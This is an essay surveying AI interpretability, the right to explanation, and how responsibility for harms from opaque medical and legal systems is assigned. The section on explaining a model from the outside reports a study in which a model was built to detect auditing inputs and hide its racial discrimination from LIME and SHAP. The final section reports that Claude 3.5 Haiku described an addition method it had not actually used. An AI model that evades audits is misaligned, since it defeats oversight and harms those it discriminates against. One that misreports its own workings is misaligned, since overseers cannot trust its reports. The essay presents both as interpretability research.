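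Rudin's practical evidence comes mostly from tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or debt. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most one per cent on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find faults in the data and then correcting them.

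Later comparisons of methods for tabular data have had mixed results. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model, in which each factor makes a visible contribution to a total, with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty datasets. They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. But in the same year Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables, predicted better than earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. An interpretable model that matched the best black box of 2018 may therefore predict less well than a newer black box. The difference will probably be small where the outcome is as hard to predict as it was in Broward County, but a developer has to measure it.

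Images are harder, because a rule about single pixels would mean nothing to anyone. Rudin's colleagues built a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. It identifies a clay-colored sparrow, for example, by showing that the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. They are only partly interpretable, though. A user can see that the network matched one throat with another, but not whether colour, texture or lighting made them alike, because the network learned its measure of similarity too. Even so, seeing which parts the network used could prevent some bad mistakes. One network that read chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine,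 and a radiologist who saw that word displayed as evidence of disease would know something was wrong.

Nobody has written a short list of rules that can summarise a hospital's discharge notes. But when a decision depends on text, a hospital could have a language model pick out facts, such as whether the patient has asthma, and feed them into a score that people can understand. The opaque model would do only this first step, and a doctor could check each fact against the note. This won't work when the system's job is to produce text, so Rudin's demand for understandable models is much more practical for parole, credit and triage than for a chatbot.

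She suggests two possible rules for governments. The stricter would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. It seems better to start with the milder rule, because it would produce the evidence needed for a ban. Somebody has to pay for the work, since interpretable models take expertise and computing time to build, and a company would struggle to charge courts a licence fee for a model that consists of three simple rules.

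### Why people are owed reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the demand for reasons in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). People spend much of their lives under institutions that they can't easily avoid, such as employers, welfare offices and courts. To look after their interests, they need to know how these institutions make decisions. Vredenburgh calls looking after one's interests in this way "informed self-advocacy", which includes planning before a decision and contesting it afterwards.

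Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. If she knows that the office averages her earnings over three months, she can plan for a month with extra work. If the office refuses her and she learns that it counted a loan from her brother as earnings, she can show that it made a mistake. Without reasons she can do neither, and she can't tell whether she has grounds to complain. She needs to know which rule the office applied, which facts about her it used, and what is supposed to justify the rule, but she doesn't need to follow the mathematics.

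A regulator or charity would need the same information to argue the woman's case for her, and she is still the person most likely to recognise her brother's loan.

Reasons also matter to the people who make and apply rules. Strandburg describes large decision systems as a division of labour in which legislators or the public set the goals, rule-makers turn the goals into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to cases. Having to explain a rule helps at each stage. Rule-makers who must write down their reasoning tend to notice its gaps, and they have more to lose if it is biased or careless. Outsiders who read the rule can think of cases it would handle badly. Adjudicators can use the explanation to decide when to make an exception. A court can apply a blood-alcohol limit without knowing why it was set at that level, but a judge can't sensibly depart from a recommended sentence without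 knowing which factors went into the recommendation.

To the objection that people are opaque too, Strandburg replies that this is exactly why the law demands reasons from officials.

Strandburg thinks an agency that uses an opaque model can still explain much about its decisions. It can say what it wants to assess, which recorded outcome it uses as a proxy, which facts the model uses, and how officials should combine the score with everything else. It can also publish a summary of the training data and the test results. Strandburg would require all of this and would not let companies withhold the main design choices as trade secrets. But the agency cannot explain how the model gets from the facts to the score, so nobody can read the rule and work out what it would do in an unusual case. Researchers noticed the problem with asthma only once they had a rule to read. Strandburg would let the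 public decide, case by case, whether the benefits of an opaque tool outweigh this loss. She fears that a ban might lead agencies and courts to deny that the duty to explain applies to such tools at all.

### The nearest loan the bank would have approved

A counterfactual explanation is an attempt to give the applicant something useful without opening the model. It states what would have had to be different for her to get the result she wanted. If x is her application and f is the model, the bank looks for another application x′ that solves this problem:

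make d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) = "approve"

Here d measures how far apart two applications are. The bank only has to try out different inputs, so it can keep its model secret.

Suppose a bank scores applicants as follows, with money in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 30:

score = income − 2 × debt + 2 × years in current job

An applicant earns $40,000, owes $15,000 and has been in her job for five years. Her score is 40 − 30 + 10 = 20, so the bank refuses her. She needs ten more points, and assume that the bank considers only changes to her income and debt. It could truthfully give her either of two answers:

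- "If you had earned $50,000, we would have approved the loan." (50 − 30 + 10 = 30)
- "If you had owed $10,000, we would have approved the loan." (40 − 20 + 10 = 30)

The answer closest to her application depends on how the bank measures distance. In dollars, the debt answer is closer, because it changes her application by $5,000 rather than $10,000. But banks may prefer to measure each change against how much applicants usually differ, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested when they proposed these explanations for automated decisions. If incomes typically differ by $20,000 and debts by $5,000, the income answer is half a typical difference away and the debt answer is a whole one, so the income answer is closer even though the applicant and the model are the same.

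The income answer leaves out the option of paying off some debt instead, and the credit for years in her job. If she finds a new employer who pays her $50,000, her years drop to zero, her score is 50 − 30 + 0 = 20, and the bank refuses her again. The debt answer leaves out income, and it also leaves out her savings, which are not an input to the model. She might spend her last $5,000 on the debt and have nothing left for an emergency.

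She can't learn from either answer why a dollar of debt should count twice as much as a dollar of income. The answers also give her little help in contesting the decision. Suppose $5,000 of her recorded debt is a loan she has already repaid, so the bank should have approved her. The debt answer might prompt her to check the record, but the income answer would lead her to try to earn more money. With a readable score, she could see all three factors, find the error and choose the change that suits her.

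### Whether interpretability is the right means

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that researchers use "interpretability" to mean several different things, and that people rarely want it for its own sake. They want to know, for example, whether they can justifiably rely on a model or whether it discriminates. If so, we should ask directly what would achieve those ends, and the answer will often be something other than interpretability.

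Obermeyer and colleagues found bias in a health program without reading its weights, which is good evidence that people can detect bias in a model without understanding its internals. The Broward County rules are perfectly readable and still produce a racial disparity, so making a model readable is not enough to prevent one.

But outcome tests detect only the problems that somebody thinks to test for. Obermeyer and colleagues were looking for a difference between black and white patients, whereas nobody on the pneumonia project was looking for asthma. A readable model is valuable partly because people can find things in it that they did not know to test for. Krishnan's argument is also weaker in the case of the woman who was refused housing benefit, because a study of the office's overall accuracy would not reveal her brother's loan. For her, and for Sullivan's prisoner, receiving reasons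 is part of fair treatment as well as a way of getting a better result. Krishnan's argument does imply that anyone who calls for interpretability should say what it is for. A judge deciding whether to depart from a score, an engineer looking for faults and an applicant planning her next attempt need different things, and experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help them.

### Public reasons

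The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk raises a different objection in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*. She accepts that explanations can help individuals but argues that the usual kinds leave people more dependent on officials and experts. One of her cases is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and can cancel students' visas based on the results. In the first month and a half, 1,400 visas were reportedly cancelled.

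A counterfactual explanation might tell a student which phrases she should have left out of her posts. Pamuk worries that this would be useful to other students who want to keep their visas, because it would teach them what not to say without anyone having to defend the policy. The government would gain more power over all of them, even though each would gain some power over the outcome.

Publishing technical details would not solve the problem either. The department could disclose the type of model and the phrases it weights most heavily. If verses from the Quran were among them, people might suspect bias, but they would need specialists to interpret the weights. Many of those specialists work for the companies that build such systems, and citizens have no good way to hold them to account. The separate methods experts use to explain a black box also involve choices about what to include,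 and may not describe the model faithfully.

Pamuk proposes a "system-level justification", in which officials explain in public what they want the system to achieve, what it actually optimises, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from it. For the visa policy, they would have to say what they count as support for terrorism, whose posts they used as examples, and how many wrongly cancelled visas they will accept to avoid missing one sympathiser. Citizens could then challenge them in hearings, in the press or by protest, and officials should risk losing their jobs over some of these challenges.

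She thinks this is roughly what happened in Britain in 2020, when the government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic. An algorithm assigned grades based partly on each school's past results, and almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they had expected. Good students at large state schools suffered most. The government said it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. People could see how those aims had produced the unfairness. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department both resigned, although the algorithm was legal.

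The example is not conclusive. Pamuk acknowledges that the algorithm did not use machine learning, and students had seen their grades regardless of what the government said, so it is hard to know how much difference the justification made. The students harmed were also a large group and had voters' support. Foreign students cannot vote in American elections, and a policy that treats them badly may be popular, so they would still need rights that do not depend on persuading the public.

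The Allegheny Family Screening Tool shows another difficulty. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use it to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, and they have been unusually open about it. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and an evaluation commissioned by the county found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions and argued that staff had reduced them only by distrusting its recommendations. Pamuk objects that officials never publicly defended the tool's aims and trade-offs to the families it affects most. They should, but the dispute is partly about facts, and those families would still need someone with technical skill to tell them whether the disparities were real. Strandburg suggests that groups acting for the families employ or share their own data scientists, so that the experts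 the families depend on would work for them.

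## Proposals to change how responsibility is assigned

Readable models and stated reasons do little for a patient if the best system for detecting her illness is opaque and everyone who used it was careful. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to check a woman's scan for lung cancer. The developer tested the network properly and reported that it misses one cancer in twenty, and the hospital confirmed this figure on its own patients. A radiologist also looks at the scan, sees nothing that she or her colleagues would normally follow up, and accepts the network's negative result. A year later the woman learns that she already had a tumour at the time of the scan and that it has spread, but nobody can tell her why the network missed it.

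The developer, hospital and radiologist all followed accepted practice, so none of them is to blame by the usual standards of knowledge and control. Several philosophers would keep using such systems but change what responsibility requires or who can bear it. Their proposals would give this patient different remedies, ranging from an apology to financial compensation.

### Meaningful human control

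Campaigners and governments worried about autonomous weapons widely agreed that these should stay under "meaningful human control", but had no detailed account of what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed an account that they hoped would also apply outside the military.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person has the control that responsibility requires if the process behind her action would respond to strong reasons for acting differently, and if that process is her own. A man with agoraphobia may see every reason to run into the street and help someone, but his phobia prevents him from acting on those reasons. Someone who decides an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result,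 because she chose to rely on the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and they turn Fischer and Ravizza's requirements into two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. The lung network should report a tumour if and only if the patient has one. It should also flag doubtful scans if doctors think a missed cancer is far worse than a needless biopsy.

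A system can give correct answers without tracking the right thing. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures, but it was only checking for snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't expect perfection, so one missed tumour wouldn't prove that the lung network fails to track cancer. But if the network had learned to recognise the scanner the hospital uses for its sickest patients, it would never have tracked cancer at all. They require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, and a hospital that can't look inside the network has to demonstrate this by testing it on many scanners and kinds of patient.

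Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may fairly hold her to account for those effects. She does not have to follow the network's computation or be watching when it makes a mistake. Like the driver with epilepsy who chose to drive, she can be responsible because of an earlier decision. A pilot, for example, may have to rely on an automatic system to avoid a collision in a split second. He has a duty to check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible.

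The proposal therefore relaxes the demand for control at the moment of harm and for knowledge of why the system produced a particular output. It is still quite strict, because one person has to both understand the system and feel responsible for it. Suppose the developer's engineers know that the network often misses tumours next to scar tissue, but believe that the radiologist makes the real decision. The radiologist agrees that the decision is hers, but thinks the network works well on scarred lungs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar military case involving programmers and commanders, and conclude that it contains a responsibility gap even though nobody meant any harm.

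The remedy is to change the arrangement before anyone gets hurt. The hospital could train its radiologists on the network's weaknesses and test what they have learned. It could also send every patient with scarred lungs to a second radiologist, much as a city could give separate lanes to automated cars that handle cyclists badly. These measures cost money and staff time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also warn against assuming that people can carry out a duty just because a procedure assigns it to them. Experiments are needed to find out whether doctors can catch a machine's mistakes.

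If the hospital has done all this, whoever understood the network's limits and approved its use, perhaps the head of radiology, answers for the missed tumour. The patient can demand that he defend accepting one missed cancer in twenty. If his defence is good, she will have an explanation but nobody to blame and no compensation. Human control also doesn't guarantee good aims. A hospital that wanted to save on biopsies could make the network less sensitive, and the network might still be under the hospital's control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and call meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

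### Judgement and virtue

Tracing depends on people who understand a system well enough to know when to rely on it. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) accept that users may never be able to see how an opaque system reaches its outputs, and they want institutions to focus more on training them. They write mostly about soldiers but think the argument extends to other fields, including medicine.

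Wood and Rebera start from the view, which goes back to Aristotle, that nobody can write down good judgement as a set of rules. A virtuous person sees what a situation calls for. An officer may hesitate to fire on an enemy soldier who is bathing, although the laws of war allow it, and the designers of a targeting system could never list every such consideration in advance. They think people can apply the same sensitivity to the system itself, and that an operator gets to know it much as a handler would an animal, by picking up subtle signs that it is near the limit of what it can do.

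They also describe judgement as a resource that runs out. A radiologist can make only so many careful decisions before she gets tired. By default, she should leave an opaque system switched off unless it clearly improves matters. She should use it when she expects to run out of judgement before she has made the day's important decisions, and when neither her colleagues nor a simpler program can help. She should have almost no judgement left by the end of the day, and if she has plenty, she delegated too much. Her superiors should take the decision away from her if she lacks the character or experience to make it.

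This advice suits a commander under sudden attack better than a hospital. A radiologist who ends every shift exhausted has no energy left for the patient who arrives late. If the lung network finds more tumours than she does even when she is fresh, the exception for systems that clearly improve matters will replace the default for every scan. She may then gradually lose her skill at reading scans. Wood and Rebera admit they have no sure remedy when a system always takes over the same task.

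On Wood and Rebera's view, nobody has to explain the network's output, and the radiologist answers for when and how she relied on it. That is fair only if she could have learned to rely on it well, and they say little about how users would learn of a system's mistakes. An animal handler knows within seconds if her dog has misunderstood her. The radiologist learns of the network's false alarms fairly soon, because the biopsies come back clear. But when the network misses a tumour and she agrees with it, nothing reveals the mistake for months, and by then the patient may have gone to another hospital.

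If she reads 4,000 scans a year with the network and one patient in a hundred has cancer, the network will miss about two of the 40 cancers. She may hear about one of those misses, or neither, but she will see many false alarms. She could therefore conclude from experience that the network is too cautious, which would be dangerous if it missed her next patient's tumour.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that intuitions are trustworthy only where events are regular enough to predict and people can learn the regularities through practice and feedback. An opaque network may meet neither condition, especially if its developer keeps retraining it.

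A hospital could supply much of the missing feedback by following up patients whose scans the network classified as clear, telling its radiologists about any cancers that appeared later, and mixing old scans with known outcomes into their daily work. Radiologists could probably develop judgement this way, though it would depend on the hospital's records at least as much as on their character. Without such records, a radiologist might become more confident every year without getting better at spotting the network's misses.

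### Answering without being at fault

In 2015 the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a senior commander should voluntarily accept, as a condition of her post, blame and punishment for whatever her autonomous weapons do. A hospital's medical director could do the same for the lung network, and so answer for the missed tumour. In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) call the proposal a form of scapegoating. They add that it would not work for self-driving cars, because their users hold no high office that could justify blaming them.

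Kiener, who thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility, has also considered what people could do if there were a responsibility gap. He argues against Champagne and Tonkens that people cannot make themselves blameworthy by announcing that they are. If the medical director did nothing wrong, blaming her is a mistake, whatever she has signed, just as it would be a mistake to hate someone merely because he declared himself worthy of hate. If she did do something wrong, she is already to blame and the announcement adds nothing.

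Kiener thinks she can take on answerability, a duty to explain what happened. This may bring further duties to apologise, find out how the patient is and take precautions against a repetition. He compares it to making a promise, which creates a new duty and gives the other person some power to insist on it or release the person who made it. A patient harmed by a machine has a similar interest in somebody owing her an explanation, so that people don't treat her illness as a mere misfortune to file with an insurance company. People can take on this duty before or after the harm, but only if they were involved in building or using the system, and an offer from a stranger might even be insulting.

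Kiener drops the requirement of fault but also gives up blame. In the example, the radiologist was closest to the harm, while the developer may have contributed more to it, and either could take responsibility. They could tell the patient how the hospital chose the network, offer to recheck other patients' scans, and report back on what they changed. They could not tell her why the network missed her tumour, so opacity limits how fully they could meet the duty to explain. Still, much of what she is likely to want does not require understanding how the network works.

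The main drawback is that perhaps nobody will volunteer, because a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a strong reason to keep quiet. Kiener thinks volunteering may be a moral duty when the harm is severe and nobody else can meaningfully do it, and that certain posts could require people to be answerable. Such a requirement seems more dependable, since a hospital could name the answerable doctor before it starts using the network. But the hospital would have to avoid naming whoever is most junior. That doctor could become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who unfairly absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having no say in its design.

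Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would go further than Kiener and make the user fully accountable, which includes being open to blame. They argue that people have a right to act freely only if they recognise the same right in others and accept punishment for violating it. A machine can't do this, so it has no right to act on its own and can act only on a right its user lends it. The hospital would therefore answer for the network's mistakes as if they were its own. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke expect this to make users more careful and indirectly encourage companies to make safer machines.

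However, the hospital knows less about the network than the developer does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also deny that knowingly taking a risk is enough to make someone responsible for the result, and a careful hospital could use that point against them.

### Groups and machines as responsible agents

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organised groups are themselves moral agents, and that their responsibility cannot be reduced to that of their members. A hospital could then be responsible in its own right, although people who call a hospital responsible often mean that somebody who works there is. Suppose a hospital's radiologists notice a few missed tumours, its records office notices more patients returning with advanced cancer, and its purchasing department receives a warning from the developer. No employee knows enough to act, but the hospital has all the information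 and should put it together.

Group responsibility doesn't require any one human being to have the relevant knowledge and control. It seems right for this version of the case, and List thinks it could prevent some responsibility gaps. But it doesn't help with the original version, in which the hospital had no warnings and had checked the network properly. Extending it to that case would mean blaming an organisation for something we would excuse in a person.

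Some lawyers would treat the machine itself as the responsible party. *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019) cites Lawrence Solum's 1992 point that corporations are legal persons and can be criminally liable although they are not human. It also quotes Chopra and White, who suggest that punishing one artificial agent could deter others if they were intelligent enough, because corporations take one another's punishments very seriously. But corporations do so because the people who run them may lose money or their jobs. Punishing the lung network would achieve nothing unless the developer also corrected it, which the developer can do without punishing it.

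*On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021) cites two documents from the political debate about holding artificial agents legally responsible. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they cause. In an open letter to the Commission, the signatories denied that liability for such machines would be impossible to prove without this status.

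List has since extended his argument from groups to machines. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to his 2021 article, he thinks regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it functions as a moral agent or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. A moral agent here can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, has access to the relevant knowledge, and controls what it does. The lung network can't judge whether it is wrong to miss a tumour, so a person or company would have to take on the liability.

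The reply objects that requiring machines to be moral could deprive patients of very useful ones, given how often human doctors misdiagnose people. The network would also need its own funds to compensate the patient. If the law does not let it own anything, the developer will probably hold the funds, which is ordinary corporate responsibility. If the law does let it own property, the developer could put a small sum in the network's name and tell the patient that she has no further claim.

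List's alternative, an agreement making someone else liable, would at least compensate the patient. The reply objects that this creates too much responsibility, because it places the whole cost of a tool that benefits society on someone who, by assumption, is not fully responsible for the harm. People who run a company at least accepted that role, while the programmers of a system that keeps learning may lose contact with it once it is on the market. The objection is stronger against blaming the programmers than against charging a developer that profits from every scan.

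### Compensation without fault

The reply to List prefers a no-fault insurance scheme for medical AI, which would separate compensation from responsibility. Under such a scheme, a patient might have to show that the network missed her tumour and that the delay harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. A fund would pay her, and nobody would have to take the blame. She could avoid a lawsuit, but she might not get an explanation unless the fund's rules required one.

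Such a fund also invites abuse. The philosopher Alan Rubel and his colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's responsibility by handing decisions to something else. One of their examples is Facebook, whose automated system facilitated anti-Semitic advertisements. The company promised to change its practices but cited the system's complexity to deny responsibility for what had already happened, even though it controlled the system and profited from the advertisements. A no-fault fund might let a company in this position avoid responsibility without having to cite complexity.

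Suppose 100 hospitals pay equal shares into a fund, and one of them saves money by not checking its network. If the network misses a tumour and the fund pays the patient $300,000, the careless hospital's share is $3,000, which may be less than it saved. The fund could charge more to hospitals and developers whose systems cause more claims, and recover its money from any that were negligent. This would make fault matter again, but the fund's lawyers and statisticians, rather than the patient, would have to prove it.

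A fund could also record the tumours that each network missed and share this record with radiologists, who would otherwise hear of very few of these misses. Doctors might report them more readily if doing so did not expose them to blame.

### Whether some gaps are welcome

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes leave a responsibility gap open, because doing so spares people blame for choices that nobody could get right. In a tragic choice, a person has two obligations and can't meet both, and neither cancels the other. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator will fail one of them whatever she does, and she will probably keep feeling that she failed him. People cope with such choices by pretending there is no conflict, by handing the choice to somebody else, or by accepting responsibility and living with the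 consequences.

Handing the choice to another person often just moves the burden. Facebook's content moderators spare other users from seeing traumatic material by looking at it themselves, and many find the job very distressing. As far as anyone can tell, present-day machines feel no distress. Danaher concludes that it can be right to let a reliable machine make a tragic choice and then not look for someone to blame. He would not do this for every decision, and he wants people to discuss openly beforehand whether the choice really is tragic.

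Danaher's argument would not cover the missed tumour, because there was a correct answer to whether the woman had cancer and the network got it wrong. The argument applies better to a decision about scarce resources. For example, the hospital might have one appointment left for a more detailed scan and two patients who need it equally urgently. A program gives it to one of them, and the other patient's cancer then spreads.

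The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci would reply that the hospital's managers are as responsible as if they had chosen between the patients themselves, because they decided to let the program choose. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself could not be. Two farmers who both claim a field may be right to call in an arbitrator, and they are not to blame for where he draws the boundary. Danaher also thinks it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, so the managers would have deserved little blame even if they had made the choice themselves.

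But if it is unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, people could stop blaming doctors for them without using a machine. Danaher hopes that machines will disrupt a habit of blaming that is otherwise hard to change, and they may. A legal scholar who had written in favour of closing accountability gaps welcomed his paper in Jotwell, an online journal of reviews, but noted that Danaher is more concerned with moral responsibility than with legal liability. The hospital could still have a duty to pay even if its managers were relieved of guilt, and Danaher suggests social insurance funds for serious harms that nobody anticipated.

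His argument is harder to accept when he says it may sometimes be better if a system does not make clear how it weighs competing values. This might protect the managers from blame, but the patient who lost the appointment may still want to know whether the program counted her age against her, even if she agrees that nobody deserves blame. The managers could tell her without admitting guilt because, as Kiener describes it, people can answer for a decision without having done anything wrong.

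## Whether a model's learned knowledge can now be inspected

The hospital's managers can't tell the patient whether the program counted her age against her unless somebody can find out. Matthias thought in 2004 that we can't see what a neural network has stored or what is missing from it. A researcher can refute the first claim by finding one piece of stored knowledge and showing that the network uses it, but to refute the second, she would have to search the whole network and be sure she had overlooked nothing.

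### Explaining a model from the outside

The first widely used methods relied on feature attribution, which estimates how much each input, such as a patient's age or a word in an e-mail, contributed to an output. They added an explanation afterwards, without changing the opaque model or looking inside it.

One such method is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs them all through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. For the patient who lost the appointment, LIME would vary her age, symptoms and test results, record the program's scores, and produce something like

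score ≈ b + w₁ × age + w₂ × symptoms + w₃ × test result

If w₁ is large and negative, her age probably counted against her. The formula describes the program only for patients similar to her, and the formula for a younger patient might be very different.

Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a program badly, so that it told wolves from huskies by detecting snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, and ten of them trusted the program at first. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three did.

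SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, borrows a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing winnings among the members of a team. Suppose a program gives the average patient a 20 per cent risk of cancer. If it knows only that a patient smokes, it says 30 per cent. If it knows only that there is a shadow on her scan, it says 40 per cent, and if it knows both, 70 per cent. The credit each fact gets depends on which one comes first:

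- With smoking first, smoking adds 10 points and the shadow adds 40.
- With the shadow first, the shadow adds 20 points and smoking adds 30.

SHAP averages over the possible orders, so smoking gets 20 points and the shadow gets 30. Together they account for the whole difference between 20 and 70 per cent. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so SHAP usually relies on approximations or shortcuts.

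SHAP's neat arithmetic doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, one that describes what actually caused the output. SHAP typically fills in values from other patients to estimate what the program would output if it didn't know whether the patient smokes. This can create people who could not exist, such as a six-year-old who has smoked for thirty years. LIME's altered copies can be impossible in the same way. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this defect by building a program that predicted reoffending from race alone when given a real person's record, but from an irrelevant factor when it detected an artificial one. LIME then ranked the irrelevant factor as the most important. SHAP often did too, though the method was less effective against it. A vendor could hide discrimination from an auditor in this way, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions with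 software that detected when they were being tested.

Explanations can also fail when nobody is cheating. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported a test of methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, so the highlights should have changed. Some methods did produce very different highlights. Others, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same ones as before, so those highlights could not have shown what the classifier had learned, even if they looked sensible.

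LIME's explanation about the snow was still correct, so feature attribution can be useful despite these experiments. But someone has to check an explanation against the model, and neither LIME nor SHAP includes a check on what happens inside it. Later researchers found a more direct way to check, by altering the network's internal state and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

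### Reading a network's internal features

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify the internal features and computations by which a network produces its outputs. It begins by recording the network's activations, which are the numbers each layer produces while processing a particular input. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Anyone who has the model can easily record its activations, but they are hard to interpret because a single unit usually responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because the network represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

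The next step is to separate the concepts again. Researchers train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of simpler patterns:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here h is the list of activations at some point in the model, each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in h. Training pushes nearly all the a's to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. A researcher then reads the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label such as "Texas". The best-known tool for finding these features is the sparse autoencoder. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a relative of it with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic.

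They then traced how the features influence one another. The model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The trace showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both explanations were partly right.

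The trace describes a substitute model built from the labelled features, which only approximates the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the trace by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had stored the fact that Dallas is in Texas and used it to answer.

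One of their medical examples is closer to the questions a hospital would ask. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. After the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

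A radiologist would welcome that kind of evidence about the lung network. But the symptoms were textbook ones. In a less clear-cut case, a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model proposed asking about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had compared the possible diagnoses. They warn against trusting a model's medical answers without human experts.

Matthias's first claim is therefore false as a general statement, though it still holds for most of what a large model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a small fraction of the mechanism. They chose the prompts and judged what counted as insight themselves, so this doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that a person needs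 a few hours to understand the trace for a prompt of tens of words.

Some of the gaps in these traces are systematic, because the method does not explain attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words to draw on. If the model picks "1945" from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the trace shows that it chose option B because something had marked option B as correct. The trace does not show how the model recognised the right date, which is the step that most needs explaining.

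Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have together replicated and extended the tracing method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. The findings therefore don't depend only on one company's claims about its own product.

### How a model added 36 and 59

An easier way to learn how a model reached an answer would be to ask it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools.

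The trace, however, showed two sets of features working in parallel. One set estimated the total, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, without any step in the trace that corresponded to carrying a 1.

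The same features were active when the researchers asked for the explanation in the same conversation, so the model had not switched to the school method. It described a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the way it had used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and separately learned to do sums through repeated adjustment of its weights, with no human method to copy.

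The researchers tested their explanation in an unexpected case. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model seemed to be calculating the year of publication by adding the volume number to a starting year of 1959, since 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. They would have been unlikely to predict this change if their explanation of the feature had been made up.

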